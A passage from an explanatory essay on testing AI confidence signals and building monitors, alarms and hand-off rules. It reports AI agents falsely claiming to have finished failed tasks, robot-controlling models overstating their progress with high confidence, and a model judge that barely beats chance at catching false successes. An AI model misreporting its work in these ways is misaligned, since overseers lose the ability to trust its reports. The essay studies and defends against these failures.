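Quantization doesn't always lower performance as expected either. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at two levels of precision. On arts questions, the compressed model scored higher on the performance measure (0.891) than the more precise one (0.559).

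Cacioli's results also show why testers should avoid scores that divide by performance. One such score, the M-ratio, divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a measure of performance. Arts had the lowest M-ratio of four subjects in the compressed model (0.606) and the highest in the precise one (1.542), while AUROC ranked the subjects in the same order in both models. Cacioli attributes the change in M-ratio rankings to the division, although for arts the numerator changed about as much as the denominator.

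A signal that passes at every step may still miss natural failures, which can differ from anything the tester tried. Damaging the system can also disrupt the signal itself, so confidence may fall for reasons unrelated to the fall in accuracy.

### 4. Swap the systems

A signal may depend only on how hard a task looks. To check this, the tester runs two systems with similar overall accuracy on the same tasks and uses system A's signal to predict both systems' results. If the signal predicts B's successes as well as A's, it reflects the tasks rather than A's competence.

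The clearest evidence comes from tasks that only one of two systems, A and B, gets right. On these tasks A succeeds exactly when B fails, so the AUROC of A's signal for predicting A's success and its AUROC for predicting B's success add up to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the signal carries no information about which system will succeed. In Moran and Whiting's pairwise comparisons, stated confidence scored barely above 0.5.

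This test needs many tasks because only those where one system succeeds and the other fails are useful. If that happens on 20% of tasks, the tester needs 500 tasks to get 100 useful ones. With 100 useful tasks, split evenly between A's successes and B's, a worthless signal will often have an AUROC anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61 by chance. Detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 takes at least 500 useful tasks.

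The comparison leaves out failures that both systems share, so the test can't show whether the signal catches them. A signal that fails the test can still help decide which questions to send to a person, because it identifies hard ones. But it won't show that an update has made the system worse, since the questions look as hard as they did before.

### 5. Compare averages across tasks and systems

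A signal's average should rise and fall with the success rate, both when one system moves between tasks and when different systems attempt the same tasks. AUROC on a mixed test set can't establish this. Suppose a signal is really just a task label, and reads 0.90 on every spelling question and 0.30 on every logic puzzle, whatever the system. Two systems each attempt 100 of both:

| | Strong system | Weak system |
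|---|---|---|
| Right answers in spelling | 90 | 45 |
| Right answers in logic | 10 | 5 |
| Overall success rate | 50% | 25% |
| Average reading | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AUROC within either task | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC on the mixed set | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The signal can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either task, and its average is the same for a system that succeeds half as often. It still gets a high AUROC of 0.90 because, in 81% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the strong system, the right answer is from spelling and the wrong one is from logic. Another 18% of pairs come from the same task and count as ties.

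Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these effects for agents. At every step of a task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent stated how likely it was to succeed in the end. Hathidara trained it with GRPO and a Brier reward that compared each statement with the final result, then calculated AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled AUROC compares any step from a successful attempt with any step from a failed one.
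- Between-task AUROC uses each task's average confidence, so it measures whether the agent can tell which tasks it will complete.
- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task.
- Depth-matched AUROC compares attempts at the same task only at the same step number.

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores, training raised pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Between-task AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, but the gain was statistically significant for only one of the four versions. Within-task AUROC didn't improve significantly. The training seems to have helped the agent recognize which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task. Ranking tasks is closer to what a competence signal needs to do, but the tasks may be hard for any agent, so the result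 still needs a swap test.

A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones well won't necessarily rank tasks well by accuracy. Cho and colleagues measured both abilities on seven multiple-choice tasks. Qwen3-4B's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than Qwen3-1.7B's (AUROC 0.76 compared with 0.68), but its average confidence ranked the tasks slightly worse (a correlation with accuracy of 0.61 compared with 0.68). With only seven tasks, the difference in ranking could easily be chance. Small samples are the main weakness of this test, because each task or system supplies just one data point, however many questions are asked.

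### 6. Beat dull baselines

A signal should predict success better than a trivial baseline, such as a constant, the length of the question, or the number of steps taken so far.

Step number is a surprisingly strong baseline, because failing agents often keep going after successful ones have finished. Judging from Hathidara's figures, failed attempts in ALFWorld were about four times as long as successful ones. If every success takes 10 steps and every failure takes 40, a baseline that scores each step lower than the one before has an AUROC of 0.88 over all steps, because three quarters of the steps in failed attempts come after every success has ended.

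Hathidara tested a similar baseline, built from the step number and the length of the agent's output, on recorded attempts in three environments. The last column shows the AUROC of the trained agent's confidence after removing whatever those two numbers could predict.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length | Trained confidence, adjusted |
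|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The baseline beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The adjusted figures are still well above chance, so training added information beyond the agent's position in the task. When agents acted live in ALFWorld, step number alone matched or beat every trained version across all steps, but fell to 0.50 over the first three steps. The early steps are therefore a much fairer test of confidence, and they are also when a warning is most useful.

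The right baseline for calibration is a constant prediction equal to the base rate of success. Only 5.7% of the live agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, so always predicting a 5.7% chance of success would give a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. Training cut the agent's Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, and Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate.

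*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a clearer improvement over a constant prediction. It combined seven measures that take little compute, such as agreement between samples and output length, to predict which of 100 answers were right. The Brier score was 0.147, compared with 0.236 for always predicting the 62% success rate. Of the 50 top-ranked answers, 47 were right, but the ranking was poor below that. Only 6 of the next 25 were right, compared with 9 of the last 25.

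For written questions, testers can reuse Moran and Whiting's set of dull features, which includes word count, reading level, negations, mathematical notation and question words such as "why". Moran and Whiting combined these with features of the models' writing and found that the length of a model's reasoning about its confidence had the largest weight. Longer reasoning was associated with failure on every benchmark.

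Losing to a baseline doesn't prove that a signal is blind, since the baseline may itself contain information about competence, but the signal may not be worth using. The test also depends on the tester's choice of baselines, because a signal can beat all of them by picking up some other superficial feature.

### Measuring competence with labelled trials

Having a system try a task and checking the results is often the quickest way to learn whether it can do the task. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 successes in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)^30, which is about 4% when p is 10%. Thirty straight successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%.

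When no trial fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 trials. If 3 of the 30 trials fail, the bound rises to about 24%. These figures assume that the trials are a random sample of the work the system will do.

Cho and colleagues compared this approach with confidence on their seven multiple-choice tasks. They estimated a model's accuracy on each task from its average softmax confidence over the answer choices, and separately from a few labelled questions, which they resampled 100 times. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

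| Model | Average confidence | 1 label | 4 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 | 39.9 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5 | 34.3 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.9 | 26.3 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

For the two Qwen3 models, four labelled questions gave a better estimate than confidence did. Qwen3.5-4B's confidence gave a better estimate than 16 labelled questions but a worse one than 64. An engineer couldn't have known which kind of model they had without labels.

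Recalibration makes the comparison a fairer test of confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a classifier's confidence separately for each class until it matches accuracy on labelled validation data, then estimates accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Across 6,572 test settings, mostly involving changes such as a different medical scanner, MOVAL's estimation error on real-world classification was 43% lower than that of earlier methods. This is valuable where labelling requires a specialist. But like any recalibration, MOVAL needs labels at the start and depends on the adjustment still working after the data change.

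That assumption can fail badly. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based estimates of the error rate were often far too low after conditions changed. Another label-free method, which compares the overall mix of outputs with the mix of training labels, did better.

No label-free method can work for every possible change in the data. The same new inputs and confidence scores could have different right answers, and the unlabelled data wouldn't show which were right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for classifiers that return sets of possible labels. Without limits on how the data may change, old labels and new unlabelled inputs can't determine how the scores behave for each true class, but a labelled sample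 of the new data can.

Even a miscalibrated confidence signal can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy with a given precision. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sort answers into groups by stated confidence, label a random sample from each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all the answers. Suppose 90% of answers have high confidence and 10% have low confidence, and that 90% of the labeled answers in the first group and 40% in the second are right. The estimated overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 85%. The method uses stated confidence only to group the answers, so miscalibration can't bias the estimate.

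With 200 labels, this method estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions (80.5%) with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Simple random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points, so using the confidence scores reduced the number of labels needed by roughly a fifth. This reduction depends on labelling answers from each group in proportion to its size. Labelling the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large groups.

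Using another AI model as a judge saved less human labelling. The tester still needs human labels to measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers, and many judges accepted wrong answers often. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings needed fewer human labels than direct checking.

### One signal from start to finish

In this invented example, a company uses a language model to read the total from scanned invoices. The model states a confidence with each answer, and its developer reports an AUROC of 0.80. The company is about to accept invoices in Thai and wants to know whether average confidence would reveal that the model can't read them.

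The formula allows the signal to show incompetence, since the model can write any number from 0% to 100%, and 0% means failure. The developer hasn't explained how it trained the model to state confidence, so the available documentation doesn't show that the model will give low numbers when it should.

To create tasks that must fail, the company blacks out the total on 100 invoices. For comparison, it blacks out the supplier's phone number on another 100. The model's average confidence is 35% on the first group and 91% on the second, so its confidence score can indicate failure, at least when the answer is missing.

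Next, the company damages the input by lowering the scans' resolution in three steps. Accuracy goes from 92% to 81%, 55% and 12%, while average confidence goes from 91% to 90%, 87% and 40%. Confidence drops sharply only when the scans are nearly unreadable. After the second step, the model is wrong almost half the time, but its average confidence is still 87%.

The company then runs a second model with similar accuracy. On 120 invoices that only one of the two models reads correctly, the first model's confidence predicts whether that model is correct with an AUROC of 0.53. This is well within the range expected by chance, so there is no sign that the first model's confidence reflects its own ability.

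To compare averages, the company labels 30 invoices in each language:

| Language | Correct totals | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 28 of 30 | 92% |
| German | 27 of 30 | 91% |
| Thai | 13 of 30 | 88% |

Confidence is only 4 points lower in Thai than in English, although the model gets fewer than half of the Thai totals right. The number of lines on an invoice predicts success with an AUROC of 0.79, which accounts for nearly all of the developer's 0.80.

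On this evidence, the signal is blind in practice to the failure the company cares about. The company could still use low confidence to catch invoices with a missing total. For Thai invoices, the 30 labels are already enough to put the model's accuracy between about 25% and 63%.

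## Monitors, alarms and hand-off rules

To act on a signal, an operator has to turn it into a rule, such as sending an invoice to a person whenever the system's confidence is below 50%. The rule needs a threshold, and some thresholds miss failures that the signal shows.

### Alarms set by percentile

Suppose a monitor gives each of 10,000 items a risk score and raises an alarm for the top 1%. It always raises 100 alarms. If 50 of the items are bad, a perfect monitor catches all 50, while a monitor with random scores catches 0.5 on average, because each bad item has a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%.

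| Monitor | Bad items | Alarms | Bad items caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Random | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Perfect | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Perfect | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |

An operator who sees only the number of alarms can't distinguish these four cases. Taking the top 1% replaces the scores with ranks, which hides any change that affects all the items together.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two monitors for false successes, where an AI agent reports finishing a task that it failed. When each monitor flagged the 5% of runs it rated riskiest, a small classifier based on word frequencies caught 51% of the false successes and a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge caught 6%. When each flagged 10% of runs, they caught 72% and 13%. Random flagging would catch 5% and 10%, so the judge was barely better than chance.

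Percentile thresholds are still a sensible way to allocate limited review time. If reviewers can check 100 items a day, they should check the riskiest 100. To judge the monitor, the operator also needs the share of alarms that reviewers confirm, which was 50% for the word-frequency classifier at the 10% rate. But a low share can mean either that the monitor misses problems or that there are few to find.

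### Coverage and set size in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also fixes a number in advance, but it leaves another number free to vary with competence. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure, shown here for 90% coverage:

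1. Set aside some labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, say 99.
2. Score how badly each example's true label fits the prediction, for instance as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave that label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. With n examples and an allowed error rate of α, the general rule is to take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, list every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

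The score of the new example's true label is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 old scores. In 90 of those positions it is below the cutoff, so the set contains the true label 90% of the time, even if the classifier is poor.

A useless classifier that gives random scores to ten labels can still reach 90% coverage. Each label, right or wrong, has a 90% chance of passing the cutoff, so the classifier lists nine labels on average. An accurate classifier might list one or two with the same coverage. The difference in competence therefore shows up in set size rather than coverage. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) explains that average set size depends on how accurate and well calibrated the classifier is. A set of all ten labels works much like a failure option, since it means the classifier couldn't rule anything out.

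The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can lead to poor coverage. With 99 calibration examples, a user typically gets coverage between about 87% and 93%.

### When the guarantee breaks

The argument about positions requires exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails when a cat-and-dog classifier is sent airplanes. If the classifier gives an airplane 95% for "cat", the prediction set may contain only "cat". That set is as small as the one for an easy photograph of a cat, and it can't include the right answer because the classifier has no "airplane" label.

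A change to the system can break the guarantee too. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the models and questions the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. They calibrated eight small language models for 90% coverage under each of 12 combinations of these settings, then ran them at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

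| Dataset | Calibrated on the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

For example, suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the cutoff for the set is 0.15, so three options are included. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.74, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.03, which leaves one option in the set. An operator who took small sets as a sign of competence would think the model had improved, but the smaller set is only more likely to leave out the right answer.

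One remedy is to calibrate under every setting that might be used and keep the most permissive cutoff. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that this restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. This remedy doesn't help with a setting that nobody calibrated. For new subjects, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, which improved coverage on exam questions from unfamiliar fields.

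### Robots that report on their own progress

Robots are harder to monitor because the situation changes with every action. In the benchmark *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether AI models controlling a simulated household robot can keep track of how they are doing. They built 41,321 tasks in 39 indoor scenes and ran eight models on a sample of 100, ranging from waving to finding and eating bread.

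Before each task, the models predicted which requirements they would meet. During it, they reported which requirements they had met so far, whether the last action had made progress, and what they now expected to achieve by the end. Afterwards, they judged what they had achieved. The models gave a confidence level with each report, and the researchers checked the reports against the simulator's records. The researchers also made some actions go wrong without an error message, for example by having the robot drop an object.

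All eight models were generally overconfident. Late in a task, they overestimated the share of requirements they had met by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. In one case, DeepSeek reported "no change" with 99% confidence after its robot picked up a mop and then dropped it. After wrongly reporting progress, models usually became more confident that the whole task would succeed, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would not go off.

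Confidence still carried some information. Its AUROC, pooled over all runs, ranged from 53% for Gemini 3.8 Flash judging the effect of its last action to 93% for GPT-6.1 Terra judging its current progress. Yang and colleagues suggest recalibrating confidence and using it to choose which reports to check. That seems reasonable for Terra's progress reports, but recalibration can make a weak signal look excellent. It cut the calibration error of Gemini's action judgments from 20.4% to 0.03%, the lowest in the study, by giving all of them nearly the same confidence.

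### Whether doubt leads to a hand-off

If a model decides for itself when to get help, a warning is useful only if the model acts on it in the right cases. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested this with nine open models on two sets of questions. They let each model reason about a question, then appended either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to its reasoning. The model could then continue reasoning and either answer or call a tool for help.

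The models called the tool on more of the questions with the sentence of doubt than with the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions were well placed, meaning that the model switched to the tool on a question it got wrong without help, or switched to answering alone on a question it got right without help. Changing the same number of decisions at random would have done almost as well, with a median difference of 2 points.

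The figure is below 50% partly because most changes were toward calling the tool, while the models could answer most of the questions without it. The researchers also inserted both sentences for every question, whatever the model's ability, so a model that always followed them would score no better than chance. The results therefore show that the models rarely reject a baseless warning, which makes the quality of the warning more important. They don't show that the models would fail to use an accurate one.

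The models' tool use did partly match their need for help. With no inserted sentence, in 17 of 18 model-task combinations they called the tool more often on questions they would get wrong than on those they would get right, though the median difference was only 5.6 points. Saxena and Upadhyay never ran the tools, so it is unknown how many calls would have led to a right answer.

### Whether models apply a stated threshold

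An operator can also put the hand-off rule in the prompt. For example, the rule might give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining, so that answering has the higher expected score only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tested such rules on 12 versions of four small open models, using short factual questions.

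At the 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The higher rate is weak evidence of caution, because with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Like the 100 alarms, the rate hardly depended on what it was supposed to reflect. Without the line, the same change in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, and for one model this happened on 40% of the questions.

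Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

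### Fixed thresholds tied to outcomes

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the program prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct, recalibrates the probability of "yes" using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeds the threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" prompt at 50%, about the same at 75% and slightly higher at 90%.

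The operator can set the threshold from the costs of each outcome, handing a case over when:

chance of failure × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

If a mistake costs $200 and a review costs $10, the threshold is a 5% chance of failure. Unlike a percentile rule, this one produces more hand-offs when failures become more common, as long as the estimated chances remain accurate. However, it makes the reviewers' workload unpredictable.

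Keeping the estimates accurate requires labels from the right kind of question. For one 7-billion-parameter model at the 75% threshold, Moon's program scored lower than always abstaining when recalibrated on 100 labelled questions, but higher with 200. When Moon recalibrated the 12 models on one trivia dataset and used them on another, the program released 29% of answers at that threshold and again scored lower than always abstaining.

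Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations. The tool bibtex-updater caught 82% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 5.1% of real citations. If 20 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, it raises about 16 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If 500 are fabricated, it raises about 410 correct alarms and 26 false ones. The first case may be acceptable if reviewers can dismiss false alarms quickly enough.

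### Seeding known cases

None of these alarm counts shows how many failures the monitor missed. Checking a random sample of the items that raised no alarm can help estimate that number, but it is slow when failures are rare. With the random monitor from the first example, about 1 in 200 of those items is bad, so a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no bad items.

The operator can plant known bad cases and count how many the monitor catches. If the operator hides 20 among 10,000 items, a monitor that flags 1% of items at random will catch 0.2 of them on average, while a good one might catch 18. The operator can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real bad cases the monitor missed. If it catches 90% of the planted cases and 36 real ones, there are probably about 40 real ones in total.

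Testing a monitor requires clean cases too, because a monitor that flags everything catches every planted error. *FinVerBench* (2026) planted errors in financial statements and found that models wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the clean statements. Nine of 14 test runs were severely biased toward reporting errors. Claude Sonnet 4, however, caught all 62 detectable errors and flagged none of the 43 clean statements.

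The fault-free cases in a test should include some that look suspicious. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent notices that a validation program has broken. The researchers planted faults in batches of 200 results and included 15 unaltered batches, some with unusual but genuine data, such as structures that really lack hydrogen atoms. An agent that reacts to anything unusual would raise false alarms on those unusual batches.

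In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a checking agent for diabetes risk reports caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean reports. With so few cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as 78% and the false alarm rate as high as 22%. According to the paper, its artificial cases also don't reflect the mix or frequency of errors in a clinic. The main limit of seeding is that the detection rate applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones. Someone also has to keep writing new cases and remove each one before it affects a customer or patient.

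### Competence as a margin over a standard

Factorized machine self-confidence, the framework that Israelsen and colleagues developed with their doughnut-delivery truck, builds the outside standard into the signal. Before setting off, the truck's software simulates the delivery many times and gives each result a score, z. The evaluator sets the lowest acceptable score, z*. The software then calculates:

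gain = average of (z − z*), counting results below z* as 0

loss = average of (z* − z), counting results above z* as 0

confidence = (gain − loss) / (gain + loss)

Confidence runs from −1, when every simulated delivery falls short of the standard, to 1, when every one exceeds it. Suppose half the simulated deliveries score 25 and half score −5. With a standard of 0, the gain is 12.5, the loss is 2.5 and confidence is 0.67. With a standard of 20, the gain is 2.5, the loss is 12.5 and confidence is −0.67. Lowering every score by 20 and keeping the standard at 0 would also give −0.67, so the formula reflects a uniform drop in scores, which subtracting the average would remove. On a road map where the truck couldn't avoid capture by the motorcycle gang, the indicator correctly showed that the truck had no chance of succeeding.

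These reports also helped people make decisions. In one experiment, 255 online participants each chose whether to approve or cancel a series of deliveries. Those who saw the truck's confidence in the outcome and a rating of its planning software had more successful deliveries than the other groups.

The truck in the example meets the standard of 0 only half the time but still reports 0.67, so the number isn't a probability of success. It also ignores the stakes, so an even chance of gaining or losing 1 point gives the same confidence as an even chance of gaining or losing 100. The most serious limit, which Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the simulations come from the agent's own model of the task, so the confidence is wrong if the map is wrong.

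*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) partly addresses this by repeating the assessment when the robot observes something that was unlikely under its model. In the simulation, craters and dust zones moved during a delivery, and the robot was not told. When the number of obstacles in view had a surprise score below 0.05, the robot ran new simulations and could choose a different destination. Over 100 attempts, it completed significantly more deliveries than a robot that assessed itself only at the start. The test was fairly easy, because the robot's model matched the simulated world in everything except the obstacles, which the robot was monitoring.

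### Checking results from outside

The most direct remedy is to check the result itself. Yang and colleagues recommend that robots compare each requirement with what they can currently observe, and keep checking the requirements they have already met. A check that the robot was holding the mop would have exposed DeepSeek's mistake, however confident the model was.

An outside check cannot catch a mistake that is never selected for checking. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a detector searches screenshots for the first mistake by an agent operating a phone, and a verifier then compares each suspected mistake with the screen that resulted. The verifier can reject false alarms, but it never examines mistakes that the detector missed. It raised the share of correct alarms from 87.2% to 90.8%, but the system still caught only 50.8% of the mistakes.

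Checking every result would avoid this problem, but it would take more work and is possible only where the result can be observed. A simulator records whether the robot is holding the mop. In a real kitchen, the operator would need cameras or sensors, and would have to test those too.
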